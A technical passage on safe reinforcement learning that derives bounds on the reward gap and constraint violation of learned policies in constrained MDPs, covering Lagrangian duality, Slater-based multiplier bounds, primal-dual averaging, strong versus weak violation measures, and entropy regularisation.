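# Bounding the reward gap and the constraint violation of a learned policy in safe reinforcement learning

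## The constrained problem, its dual, and the two gaps to be bounded

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of safety above a threshold. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a wireless network whose controller must maximise throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. A learned controller can fall short on either measure. Training nearly always stops before it reaches the exact optimum, so the practical question is how large each shortfall can be, given how far training got.

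The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. At each step the system is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state. Each action yields a reward r(s, a) and a safety score c(s, a), both between 0 and 1. The expected discounted reward of a policy is

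V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here the starting state comes from a fixed distribution ρ, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later steps less weight. V_c(π) is the same sum with c in place of r. Both totals lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The constrained problem is then

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≥ b

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this form with one constraint in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* and note that their guarantees extend readily to several constraints. Some authors set an upper limit on a cost instead of a lower limit on a safety score; changing the sign converts one form into the other. Both forms constrain an average over runs, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even though some individual runs score badly.

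### Two ways to fall short

The smallest useful case has one step and two actions. The risky action earns reward 1 and safety 0, the safe action earns reward 0 and safety 1, and the threshold b is 0.5. A policy is a single number p, the probability of the safe action, with V_r = 1 − p and V_c = p. The best policy that meets the constraint has p = 0.5 and earns reward 0.5. Lu and colleagues use the same problem with a threshold of 0.7, where the best policy takes the safe action 70% of the time. They show that the policies from a common training method keep oscillating instead of settling at this best policy.

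Write π⋆ for the best policy that meets the constraint. Two numbers describe any other policy π:

reward gap = V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π)

constraint violation = max(0, b − V_c(π))

The reward gap can be negative, because a policy that breaks the constraint may earn more than π⋆. The violation is zero for any policy that meets or exceeds the threshold, and positive otherwise. The two-action example gives the following values.

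| Policy | Reward V_r | Safety V_c | Reward gap | Violation | V_r + V_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky (p = 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mostly risky (p = 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Coin flip (p = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always safe (p = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the sum of reward and safety with equal weights. It is 1 for every policy, including the most dangerous one and the most wasteful one. Changing the weights does not help, because the always-risky policy scores highest when reward has the larger weight and the always-safe policy scores highest when safety does. Adding the two gaps is no better, because the always-risky policy gets −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, the same total as the optimum.

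The same thing happens in problems with many steps. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, where it can then stay or go back. If both regions carry a weight below 1, the agent maximises its score by spending half its time at the base, which leaves half for two regions that together need two thirds. If one region's weight is above 1 and above the other's, the agent stays in that region for good. If both weights equal 1, all policies score the same. The policy that solves the problem divides the time evenly among the three places, and no choice of weights singles it out.

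### The Lagrangian and the price of safety

Dual methods also combine reward and safety into one score, but they adjust the weight during training. The score is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ (V_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

The bracketed term is the slack, which is the safety total minus the threshold. It is positive when the policy exceeds the threshold and negative when the policy violates the constraint. The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of slack adds to L. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r + λc, so any standard algorithm applies. The largest value of L over all policies is the dual function D(λ), and a policy that attains it is called a Lagrangian maximiser.

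In the two-action example L = 1 − p + λ(p − 0.5). This is a straight line in p, so one of the two ends attains the maximum. The risky end gives 1 − 0.5λ and the safe end gives 0.5λ. Hence

D(λ) = max(1, λ) − 0.5λ

The dual function falls with slope −0.5 until λ = 1, where it reaches its minimum of 0.5, and then rises with slope 0.5. In general, the slope equals the slack of the maximising policy, which here is −0.5 for always risky and +0.5 for always safe. This gives the standard training rule, which raises λ when the current policy violates the constraint and lowers it when the policy has slack.

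For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least V_r(π⋆), the value of the constrained problem. The policy π⋆ meets the constraint, so its slack is at least zero and its Lagrangian is at least its reward. D(λ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, so it is at least that large too. This property is called weak duality, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the problem. D is also convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Minimising D is therefore an easy problem with one unknown per constraint, provided that one can evaluate D. Strong duality holds if the minimum equals V_r(π⋆), as in the example, where both are 0.5.

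Let λ⋆ be a multiplier that minimises D. When strong duality holds, λ⋆ has a precise meaning as a price. Write v(u) for the best reward available after raising the threshold from b to b + u. Ding and colleagues derive

v(u) ≤ v(0) − λ⋆ u

Tightening the threshold by u lowers the optimal reward by at least λ⋆u, and loosening it by u raises the optimal reward by at most λ⋆u. In the two-action example, v(u) = 0.5 − u, so λ⋆ = 1 and both bounds hold with equality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the multiplier as the price of a budget constraint. If the constraint does not bind, λ⋆ is zero, because D(λ⋆) equals V_r(π⋆) only if λ⋆ times the slack of π⋆ is zero.

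The price also limits how far a policy can profit from unsafe behaviour. No policy has a Lagrangian above D(λ⋆) = V_r(π⋆), and rearranging this gives

reward gap ≥ −λ⋆ × constraint violation

A single score, the reward gap plus C times the violation, can control the violation if C is large enough. Ding and colleagues prove that if this score is at most δ and C is at least 2λ⋆, then the violation is at most 2δ/C. With C = 2 in the two-action example, the always-risky policy has a score of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so it no longer appears optimal. Using this result requires an upper bound on λ⋆.

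The Slater condition supplies the limit. It holds when some policy π_s meets the constraint with room to spare, V_c(π_s) ≥ b + ζ for a margin ζ > 0. Ding and colleagues consider this mild in practice, since one usually knows some strictly safe policy in advance. The derivation takes one line:

V_r(π⋆) = D(λ⋆) ≥ L(π_s, λ⋆) ≥ V_r(π_s) + λ⋆ ζ

and therefore

λ⋆ ≤ (V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_s)) / ζ ≤ 1 / ((1 − γ) ζ)

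The last expression is the range of the reward divided by the Slater margin. One can compute it before training, without knowing π⋆. With several constraints and a margin of at least ζ on each, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers. Ding and colleagues keep λ between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ζ) during training. This interval is twice as long as the bound requires, which allows for the factor of 2 in their condition on C.

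In the two-action example, the always-safe policy has margin 0.5 and reward 0. The sharper form of the bound gives λ⋆ ≤ 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is exact, and the cruder form gives 2. The cruder form is nearly useless when the margin is small. If the only known strictly safe policy is p = 0.51, it gives 100, although λ⋆ is still 1. If the threshold moves to b = 1, no policy has a margin and D(λ) becomes max(1 − λ, 0). The two optimal values still agree, but every multiplier from 1 upwards is optimal, so the optimal multipliers have no upper limit.

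### Why strong duality holds without concavity

Textbook strong duality covers maximisation problems with a concave objective and a convex feasible set. Constrained MDPs are not such problems when the unknown is the policy. Suppose an agent must continue at two successive states to collect a reward of 1, and quitting at either state ends the attempt with no reward. Ignoring the discount, always continuing earns 1 and always quitting earns 0. The policy halfway between them continues with probability 1/2 at each state and earns 1/4 on average, while concavity would require at least 1/2. Ding and colleagues construct a constrained MDP in which the objective is not concave and the set of safe policies is not convex.

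The way out is to change the unknown. Instead of the action probabilities, take the discounted visitation frequencies (also called the occupancy measure),

μ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

These count how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Both totals are linear in μ: V_r(π) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and likewise V_c(π) with c. The frequencies that some policy can produce are exactly the non-negative numbers that satisfy, for every state s′,

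Σ_a μ(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. In words, visits to s′ equal the starts in s′ plus the discounted arrivals. These equations are linear too, and so is the constraint V_c ≥ b. The whole problem is therefore a linear program, and linear programs with a finite optimum have no duality gap. To get a policy back from μ, divide: π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_a′ μ(s, a′).

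In the press-on problem, averaging the frequencies of the two extreme policies gives a policy that presses on with probability 1/2 at the first state and probability 1 at the second, because only the persistent policy reaches the second state. Since reward is linear in the frequencies, this policy earns 1/2, the average of the two policies' rewards. Averaging action probabilities state by state ignored the fact that only one of the policies reaches the second state.

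The result is old. Eitan Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the primal and dual linear programs have equal values under appropriate conditions. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that derives the flow equations in full, credits the basic theory to his book on constrained MDPs. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes out both programs. The unknowns of the dual program are a value W(s) for each state and the multiplier λ. For every state and action, W(s) must be at least r(s, a) + λc(s, a) plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For a fixed λ, the smallest such W gives the best achievable total of the combined reward, so after subtracting λb the program's objective is D(λ), and the linear-programming dual is the same problem as the Lagrangian dual.

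Paternain and colleagues extended the argument to continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and the Slater condition. They take two policies, optimal for two different thresholds, and mix their visitation frequencies. The mixture is the visitation frequency of some policy, whose reward and safety totals are weighted averages of the original two policies' totals. The best reward v(u) is therefore a concave function of the threshold u, which together with the Slater condition implies strong duality.

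The proof can be pictured by plotting each policy as a point (V_c, V_r). These points fill a convex region, and a line of slope −λ⋆ touches it from above at the optimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe use the corresponding picture for minimisation problems in *Convex Optimization* to explain Slater's condition. If some point satisfies the constraint strictly, the touching line cannot be vertical, so λ⋆ is finite.

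The argument depends on allowing all randomised policies. If the agent may only use deterministic policies, the best safe reward in the two-action example drops to 0 while the minimum of D stays at 0.5, leaving a duality gap of 0.5. According to the blog post, even checking whether a deterministic policy can satisfy the constraints is NP-hard. Checking feasibility is also NP-hard in general when the constraints have different discount factors, a result the post attributes to Eugene Feinberg.

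Uncertainty about the transition probabilities can break strong duality too. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) requires the constraint to hold under the worst model in a given range, and constructs a case with a positive duality gap. The gap shrinks to zero as the range narrows to a single model. Partial observation is less of an obstacle. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the ordinary states with finitely many "superstates" and proves strong duality with the same linear program.

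### From the right price to a policy

Strong duality makes the optimal values of the primal and dual problems equal, but it does not provide an optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that every optimal policy is a Lagrangian maximiser at λ⋆, but a Lagrangian maximiser need not be optimal. In the two-action example, the Lagrangian at λ = 1 is 0.5 for every p, so every policy is a maximiser, including all four in the table, whether or not it is optimal. In the picture, the region is a line segment of slope −1, and the touching line lies along all of it.

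This is common in constrained problems. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so some maximiser at λ⋆ is deterministic. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, that maximiser does not solve it, and there is at least one other maximiser.

A multiplier λ slightly off its optimal value is no safer. At λ = 0.98 in the two-action example, D is 0.51, within 0.01 of its minimum, yet the only maximiser is the always-risky policy, with a violation of 0.5, and the same is true at λ = 0.9999. So even a very small error in D puts no useful limit on the violation of the corresponding policy. One remedy is to return an average over all the policies from training. Another is to add a small bonus for randomness to the reward, which makes the maximiser unique. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and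 Lavaei, 2021) proves that, with this bonus, an error of order ε in the dual leads to errors of order √ε in both gaps.

Maximising the Lagrangian inexactly is a further source of error, as an experiment by Paternain and colleagues shows. Their agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges, and the shorter route used the unsafe one, which the constraint required it to avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap practically vanished when they computed the Lagrangian maximiser exactly at each multiplier, but it shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step instead. In the second case, their theory guarantees only that the gap ends up near zero. Their convergence theorem bounds the dual function at the last multiplier, but not the reward gap or the constraint violation of the final policy.

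A bound on those two quantities has to account for five errors:

- The dual error ε is the amount by which D at the current multiplier exceeds its minimum.
- The inner error η is the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the Lagrangian maximum at that multiplier.
- The regularisation bias is the shift in the optimum that comes from adding a term of strength τ to the reward to make the maximiser unique.
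- The parametrisation gap ν measures how closely the trainable class of models, such as a neural network of fixed size, can imitate an arbitrary policy.
- Sampling error is the difference between the true totals V_r and V_c and their estimates from a finite number of runs.

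## Bounds for an averaged policy, where no square root appears

In the two-action example, a multiplier of 0.9999 instead of 1 causes a violation of 0.5. Averaging over all the policies from training removes this sensitivity. The reward gap and the constraint violation of the averaged policy are at most proportional to the optimisation error. The individual policies can still be unsafe, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

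### The primal-dual loop

Optimisation theory calls the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable. Primal-dual methods update both in every round. Training starts from a policy that gives all actions equal probability and from λ_0 = 0. Each of the T rounds then has two steps:

1. Improve the policy π_t slightly for the combined reward r + λ_t c.
2. Measure the slack V_c(π_t) − b and set λ_{t+1} = λ_t − κ (V_c(π_t) − b), where κ is a small step size. If the result falls outside the interval [0, C], move it to the nearer end.

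The first step does not need to find the Lagrangian maximiser. Ding and colleagues use the natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures distance between policies rather than between their parameters. For a table of action probabilities it reduces to a simple multiplication:

π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) exp( α A_t(s, a) / (1 − γ) )

Here α is the policy's step size, and ∝ means that the probabilities in each state are rescaled to sum to 1. The advantage A_t(s, a) is the expected extra combined reward from taking action a once in state s and then following π_t, compared with following π_t throughout. Each such step raises V_r + λ_t V_c or leaves it unchanged, but the reward total V_r or the safety total V_c can still fall on its own.

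The second step keeps the average violation small. As long as λ stays inside the interval, it moves in proportion to the violation, so after T rounds

λ_T − λ_0 = κ Σ_t (b − V_c(π_t))

Since λ_T is at most C, the average of b − V_c(π_t) is at most C/(κT). The terms in this average are signed, so a surplus in one round offsets a violation in another.

### From regret to one inequality

The full analysis also covers the reward and the rounds in which λ hits an end of its interval. It uses regret, which in online learning is the total by which a sequence of decisions falls short of the best fixed decision. The policy and the multiplier each have a regret bound. For the policy, the fixed decision is π⋆:

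(1/T) Σ_t [ V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) + λ_t (V_c(π⋆) − V_c(π_t)) ] ≤ δ₁

For the multiplier, it is any fixed λ between 0 and C:

(1/T) Σ_t (λ_t − λ)(V_c(π_t) − b) ≤ δ₂

The second bound takes only a few lines to prove. Moving λ_{t+1} back into the interval cannot take it further from another point of the interval, and the slack is never larger than 1/(1 − γ) in size. Expanding the square therefore gives

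(λ_{t+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_t − λ)² − 2κ (λ_t − λ)(V_c(π_t) − b) + κ²/(1 − γ)²

Summing over all rounds cancels every squared distance except the first and the last. After dropping the last one, which is not negative, the bound holds with

δ₂ = C²/(2κT) + κ/(2(1 − γ)²)

The first term decreases as κ grows and the second increases, but both are of order 1/√T when κ is proportional to 1/√T.

We add the two regret bounds. Since π⋆ meets the constraint, replacing V_c(π⋆) with b cannot increase the left-hand side. The terms in λ_t then cancel, leaving an inequality that involves the average reward gap and the average of b − V_c(π_t).

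Those averages are the totals of an actual policy. Draw one of the T policies at random before each run and follow it until the run ends. The expected reward and safety of this averaged policy π̄ are the averages over all T policies. With δ = δ₁ + δ₂, the result is

reward gap(π̄) + λ (b − V_c(π̄)) ≤ δ for every λ in [0, C]

One ordinary policy has the same two totals, namely the one whose visitation frequencies are the average of those of the T policies.

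### Splitting the inequality into two bounds

The inequality holds for every multiplier in an interval, so we can choose the most useful values. We write g for the reward gap of π̄ and v for its constraint violation.

Setting λ = 0 gives g ≤ δ at once.

If π̄ violates the constraint, then b − V_c(π̄) = v, and setting λ = C gives g + Cv ≤ δ. This does not yet limit v, because g could be very negative. The lower limit from the previous section, g ≥ −λ⋆ v, rules that out. Substituting it into g + Cv ≤ δ gives (C − λ⋆) v ≤ δ. When C is larger than λ⋆, the full result is

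v ≤ δ/(C − λ⋆)

−λ⋆ v ≤ g ≤ δ

If C is at least 2λ⋆, then C − λ⋆ is at least C/2, which recovers the bound 2δ/C from the previous section.

With δ = 0.02, C = 2 and λ⋆ = 1, the violation is at most 0.02/(2 − 1) = 0.02, and the reward gap lies between −0.02 and 0.02. Halving δ halves these limits. They are exact in the two-action example. If p̄ is the average probability of the safe action, the left-hand side of the inequality is (p̄ − 0.5)(1 − λ). Setting λ = 0 gives p̄ ≤ 0.52, and setting λ = 2 gives p̄ ≥ 0.48.

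The upper end C has to exceed λ⋆ by a clear margin. With C = 1.1, the same δ allows a violation of 0.2. With C = 1, the inequality rules out only policies that are too cautious, and the always-risky policy satisfies it. A very large C is not ideal either, because δ grows with C. This happens because the combined reward r + λc covers a wider range, which makes the policy harder to optimize, and because δ₂ contains C². Setting C to twice a known upper bound on λ⋆ is a common compromise.

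### Published guarantees

With C = 2/((1 − γ)ζ) as before, for a Slater margin of ζ, Ding and colleagues choose α = 2 log|A| and κ = 2(1 − γ)/√T, where |A| is the number of actions. After T rounds they guarantee

average reward gap ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T)

violation of the average ≤ (2/ζ + 4ζ) / ((1 − γ)² √T)

The theorem assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, that the learned policy can give any action any probability in any state, and that the algorithm can compute values exactly. The bounds do not depend on the number of states or actions. The number of rounds needed to bring both the reward gap and the constraint violation down to ε grows as 1/ε².

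The constants are large. With γ = 0.9, rewards range from 0 to 10 and the first bound is 700/√T, so guaranteeing a reward gap of 0.1, or 1% of the range, takes 49 million rounds. After as many rounds, the violation bound is about 0.09 with ζ = 0.5 and about 0.57 with ζ = 0.05, because a smaller margin requires a longer interval for λ. Ding and colleagues also analyse ordinary gradient steps on the action probabilities. Their bound for these steps shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), grows with the number of states and actions, and requires an initial policy that earns at least as much reward as π⋆.

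The argument works for other update rules too. Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, prove it for any pair of algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier. They bound the reward gap by the sum of the two regrets, suitably scaled and divided by T, and the violation by a similar sum divided by C − λ⋆. If every estimated action value is within e of the truth, the reward bound grows by

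e × [ (1 + C)/(1 − γ) + C ]

and the violation bound by the same amount divided by C − λ⋆. Estimation error therefore also enters in proportion, without a square root.

Jain and colleagues need an upper bound on λ⋆ for their framework. To obtain one, they first train a policy to maximise safety alone, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. That policy has the largest possible slack ζ, so it gives the tightest bound.

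On a small grid world, the performance of the method of Ding and colleagues varied widely with its step sizes. To avoid this, Jain and colleagues replaced both updates with coin-betting algorithms from online learning, which need no step size, and kept the 1/√T rate. Their method was much less sensitive to its settings. However, the theoretical version performed poorly because it scales the updates by a very loose upper bound. The version in their experiments rescales the multiplier's update with a heuristic, which brings back one adjustable setting.

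### What the average hides

All of these guarantees allow the policies to oscillate forever. In the two-action example, nothing damps the oscillation. The multiplicative update adds α(λ_t − 1) to the log-odds of the safe action. λ starts below 1, so the policy becomes riskier until violations push λ up to 1. The policy is riskiest at that point, so λ keeps rising and the policy becomes safer. λ is still above 1 when the policy passes p = 0.5, so the policy becomes too cautious.

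The swings are most extreme if the first step finds the exact Lagrangian maximiser. Suppose κ = 0.1 and λ = 0.975. The maximiser is always risky and has slack −0.5, so λ rises to 1.025. The maximiser is now always safe and has slack 0.5, so λ returns to 0.975. A smaller κ brings the two multipliers closer together, but the policies still alternate between the two extremes.

The average over an even number of rounds is perfect. Its reward and its safety are both 0.5, the same as for π⋆. Yet every second policy violates the constraint by 0.5. Over T rounds,

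Σ_t (b − V_c(π_t)) = 0

Σ_t max(0, b − V_c(π_t)) = 0.25 T

Lu and colleagues describe two practical drawbacks of deploying the averaged policy. The user has to store every policy from training, which takes a lot of memory for large models. The guarantee also holds only in expectation over the random draw, so the drawn policy may violate the constraint badly. In the example, a user who draws once and keeps the result has an even chance of getting the always-risky policy.

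Computing the single policy with the same totals avoids the draw, but it requires every policy's visitation frequency in every state, which is feasible to compute for a small table but difficult for a neural network. Users therefore often deploy the last policy from training, to which the bounds above do not apply. Other methods give guarantees for the last policy, usually with slower rates.

### Which violations should count?

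Unsafe policies used during training cause no harm if training takes place in a simulator and the user deploys only the average policy, but each one affects someone if the agent learns while acting in the real world. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) studied the second case in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Their agent plays T episodes of fixed length in an unknown environment and uses a new policy in each.

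There are two ways to add up the violations. The weak (or soft) measure sums the signed values b − V_c(π_t), so episodes can offset each other. The strong (or hard) measure sums only the positive parts. The reward gap can also be summed either way, since an unsafe policy may have a negative gap. A bound on the strong sum also bounds the weak sum, but a bound on the weak sum does not bound the strong sum. In the alternating example, the weak violation is zero while the strong violation grows in proportion to T.

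Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Two estimate the environment and solve a linear program for a safe policy in every episode. For these, both strong sums grow only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. The other two use a multiplier and need much less computation per episode, but Efroni and colleagues could prove √T bounds only for the weak sums. They believed the difference was real and not a weakness of their proof, and left open whether a multiplier method could achieve a strong bound.

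*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also attributes the obstacle to oscillation, which keeps individual policies from being approximately safe.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first strong bound for an efficient primal-dual method. The method adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and penalizes the square of the multiplier. Both terms pull the policy and the multiplier back a little in each round, so their cycle spirals inwards. The strong sums for reward and violation then grow at most as T^0.93.

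A strong bound limits how many episodes can have a large violation. If the total violation is at most B, at most B/x episodes can have a violation of x or more. With x = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, a bound of √T allows at most 10,000 such episodes in a million. A bound of T^0.93 allows 3.8 million, which is more than the number of episodes and so no restriction. It becomes informative only beyond 10^14 episodes.

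The method works better than its bound suggests. Müller and colleagues tested it on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which safe actions tended to earn little reward. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint throughout, while the new method's swings died down. Changing the standard method's learning rate altered the speed of its swings but not their size. The standard method did better on the weak measure. Müller and colleagues tuned their method's settings by hand because the theoretical values would have needed very many episodes to show a benefit.

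*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) reduced the growth to √T for both strong sums without solving linear programs. Its algorithm sets the multiplier to zero if the current policy appears to meet the constraint and to (L + 1)/ζ if it does not, rather than adjusting it gradually. Here L is the number of steps in an episode. The reward of an episode is at most L, so λ⋆ is at most L/ζ, and (L + 1)/ζ exceeds λ⋆ by at least 1/ζ.

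With one constraint and exact estimates, the proof applies the split from above to each episode separately. Let g_t and v_t be the reward gap and the violation in episode t, and set C = (L + 1)/ζ. The regret bound for the policy gives

Σ_t (g_t + C v_t) ≤ R

where R grows as √T. Since g_t ≥ −λ⋆ v_t, every term of this sum is at least v_t/ζ and so cannot be negative. A good episode therefore cannot offset a bad one. The total violation is at most ζR, and the positive reward gaps add up to at most R. Estimation errors add further terms of order √T. The method has two requirements. It needs to know ζ, and its policy update must cope with a reward that changes abruptly between episodes.

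In the two-action example, L = 1 and ζ = 0.5, so the larger multiplier is 4. With the multiplicative update, the log-odds of the safe action rise by 3α after a violation and fall by α otherwise. The policy stays close to p = 0.5, with smaller swings for smaller α. If α = 1/√T and T = 10,000, the strong violation is about 6, compared with 2,500 for the alternating policies.

The strong measure is easiest to justify when harm cannot be undone. Müller et al. and Stradi et al. both use the example of a self-driving car, where extra caution in one episode does not make up for a crash in another. Even the strong measure allows some unsafe episodes, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment has to try an action to learn that it is dangerous.

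The weak measure suits constraints on totals or averages over time, such as a limit on average power consumption. If a device may use more power today and less tomorrow, counting only the days over the limit is too strict. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, call the weak measure the standard choice for budgets and long-run averages.

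The strong measure also has a limitation, because V_c is an average over the possible runs of a policy. In the two-action example, an agent that flips a fair coin in every episode has no strong violation, yet it takes the risky action about as often as an agent that alternates between the two pure policies and has a strong violation of 0.25T. The strong measure is more informative when the safety total of a single run stays close to its expected value, or when a user might keep one of the policies.

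Zhou and colleagues give an algorithm for each measure, in a setting with continuous states where the agent must also learn which features of a state matter. The algorithm for the weak measure bounds both the total reward gap and the violation at order √T. The algorithm for the strong measure keeps √T for the violation, but its bound on the total reward gap rises to T^(3/4). These rates apply to the policies that the algorithms return. The agent also takes random exploratory actions while it learns, and including them raises the rates for both reward and violation to T^(3/4) under the weak measure and T^(7/8) under the strong one.

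## From an approximate multiplier to bounds on both gaps: the square root

A user who wants one fixed policy instead of a random draw from many can stop training at some multiplier λ and deploy the policy that maximises the Lagrangian there. Methods that minimise the dual function D work this way. They control the dual error ε, the amount by which D(λ) exceeds its minimum, so the user needs a rule that converts ε into bounds on the reward gap and the constraint violation. No such rule exists for the original problem. If the reward includes an entropy bonus, both gaps are at most of order √ε, and even the two-action example reaches that order.

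### The corner in the dual function

In the two-action example, the always-risky policy remains the maximiser as λ approaches 1 from below. Its violation stays at 0.5, while the dual error, 0.5(1 − λ), goes to zero. At λ = 0.99, the dual error is 0.005. A bound of the form "violation at most a constant times ε^k" therefore fails for every positive power k. Ying and colleagues also warn that a small dual error does not guarantee such a bound in general.

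The trouble comes from the corner of D at λ = 1. D is the maximum of a set of straight lines, one for each policy, with the policy's slack as the slope. With finitely many states and actions, the deterministic policies alone attain this maximum, so D consists of finitely many straight pieces. Along each piece the same policy remains a maximiser, and its violation stays the same however close λ is to the corner. At the corner the maximiser switches to a policy with a different slack. Lu and colleagues note that D may have no derivative where the maximiser is not unique, which also complicates minimising D by gradient steps.

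### Rounding the corner with entropy

Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

V_τ(π) = V_r(π) + τ H(π)

H(π) = E[ −ln π(a₀ | s₀) − γ ln π(a₁ | s₁) − γ² ln π(a₂ | s₂) − … ]

The discounted entropy H ranges from zero for a deterministic policy to ln|A|/(1 − γ) for a policy that gives all actions equal probability, so V_τ and V_r differ by at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ) for any policy. The constraint V_c(π) ≥ b is unchanged. In the rest of this derivation, L, D, ε and λ⋆ refer to the problem with V_τ in place of V_r, and π⋆_τ is its optimal policy. The regularised reward gap is V_τ(π⋆_τ) − V_τ(π).

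For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian maximiser now has the form

π_λ(a | s) ∝ exp( Q_λ(s, a) / τ )

Here Q_λ(s, a) is the expected combined reward, including later entropy bonuses, from taking action a in state s and then following π_λ. Every action keeps some probability, and better actions get more. If two actions are equally good, they get equal probabilities, so a tie no longer leaves the choice open. In the two-action example,

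P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − λ)/τ))

This rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as λ passes 1. At λ = 1 it is 0.5, which gives the best safe policy.

A unique maximiser gives D a well-defined slope. To see why, compare D at λ with D at some other multiplier λ′. The policy π_λ is one of the candidates in the maximum that defines D(λ′), so

D(λ′) ≥ L(π_λ, λ′) = D(λ) + (λ′ − λ)(V_c(π_λ) − b)

The right-hand side is a straight line that touches D at λ and never rises above it. Its slope is the slack of π_λ. At a corner there are several such lines, because maximisers with different slacks each supply one. When there is one maximiser and it changes continuously with λ, only one line fits, and therefore

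D′(λ) = V_c(π_λ) − b

Ying and colleagues state this for several constraints in Proposition 3.6. The slack of each constraint is then the slope of D with respect to that constraint's multiplier.

The same proposition shows that D is smooth, meaning that its slope cannot change abruptly:

|D′(λ₁) − D′(λ₂)| ≤ ℓ |λ₁ − λ₂|

In the two-action example one can compute the smoothness constant ℓ directly. The dual function is

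D(λ) = τ ln( exp(1/τ) + exp(λ/τ) ) − 0.5λ

and its second derivative is p(1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability of the safe action. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, ℓ = 1/(4τ). A smaller bonus leaves a sharper bend. With τ = 0.1, ℓ is 2.5. With τ = 0.001 it is 250, and at λ = 0.99 the policy takes the safe action with a probability of only 0.00005, so the violation is almost 0.5 again.

For problems with many steps and m constraints, Lu and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that D is smooth with

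ℓ = m / (τ (1 − γ)³)

With one constraint, their proof follows a change in λ through to the safety total:

1. Changing λ by an amount x changes the combined reward of any action by at most x, and therefore Q_λ by at most x/(1 − γ).
2. In each state, the action probabilities of π_λ change by at most 1/τ times the largest change in Q_λ, adding up the absolute changes over all actions.
3. The safety total V_c changes by at most 1/(1 − γ)² times the largest such sum in any state.

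Multiplying the three factors gives the constant, which can be large. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, it is 10,000. For the two-action example, which has a single time step and so γ = 0, the formula gives 1/τ = 10. This is four times the exact value, because the last two steps of the derivation are each loose by a factor of two.

### The violation is at most √(2ℓε)

A smooth function looks like a parabola near its minimum, so the height of D above its minimum grows with the square of the distance from λ⋆, and its slope grows in proportion to the distance. Since the slope of D is the slack, the slack is of the order of the square root of the height.

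A single step along the slope turns this picture into a bound. Let s be the slack of π_λ. For any other multiplier λ′ ≥ 0, smoothness gives

D(λ′) ≤ D(λ) + s (λ′ − λ) + (ℓ/2)(λ′ − λ)²

Suppose that π_λ has a violation v > 0, so s = −v. Raise the multiplier by v/ℓ, which is the step that makes the right-hand side smallest:

D(λ + v/ℓ) ≤ D(λ) − v²/ℓ + v²/(2ℓ) = D(λ) − v²/(2ℓ)

D cannot fall below its minimum, which lies only ε below D(λ). Hence v²/(2ℓ) ≤ ε, and

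**v ≤ √(2ℓε)**

When the violation is large, D falls steeply as λ increases. Its slope can flatten only gradually, so D must fall a long way before it levels out. But D can fall by at most ε, so a small ε rules out a large violation.

The step always increases λ, so the multiplier never becomes negative. The argument uses neither λ⋆ nor the Slater margin. With several constraints, raising the multipliers of all the violated constraints together shows that the sum of the squared violations is at most 2ℓε, so each squared violation is also at most 2ℓε.

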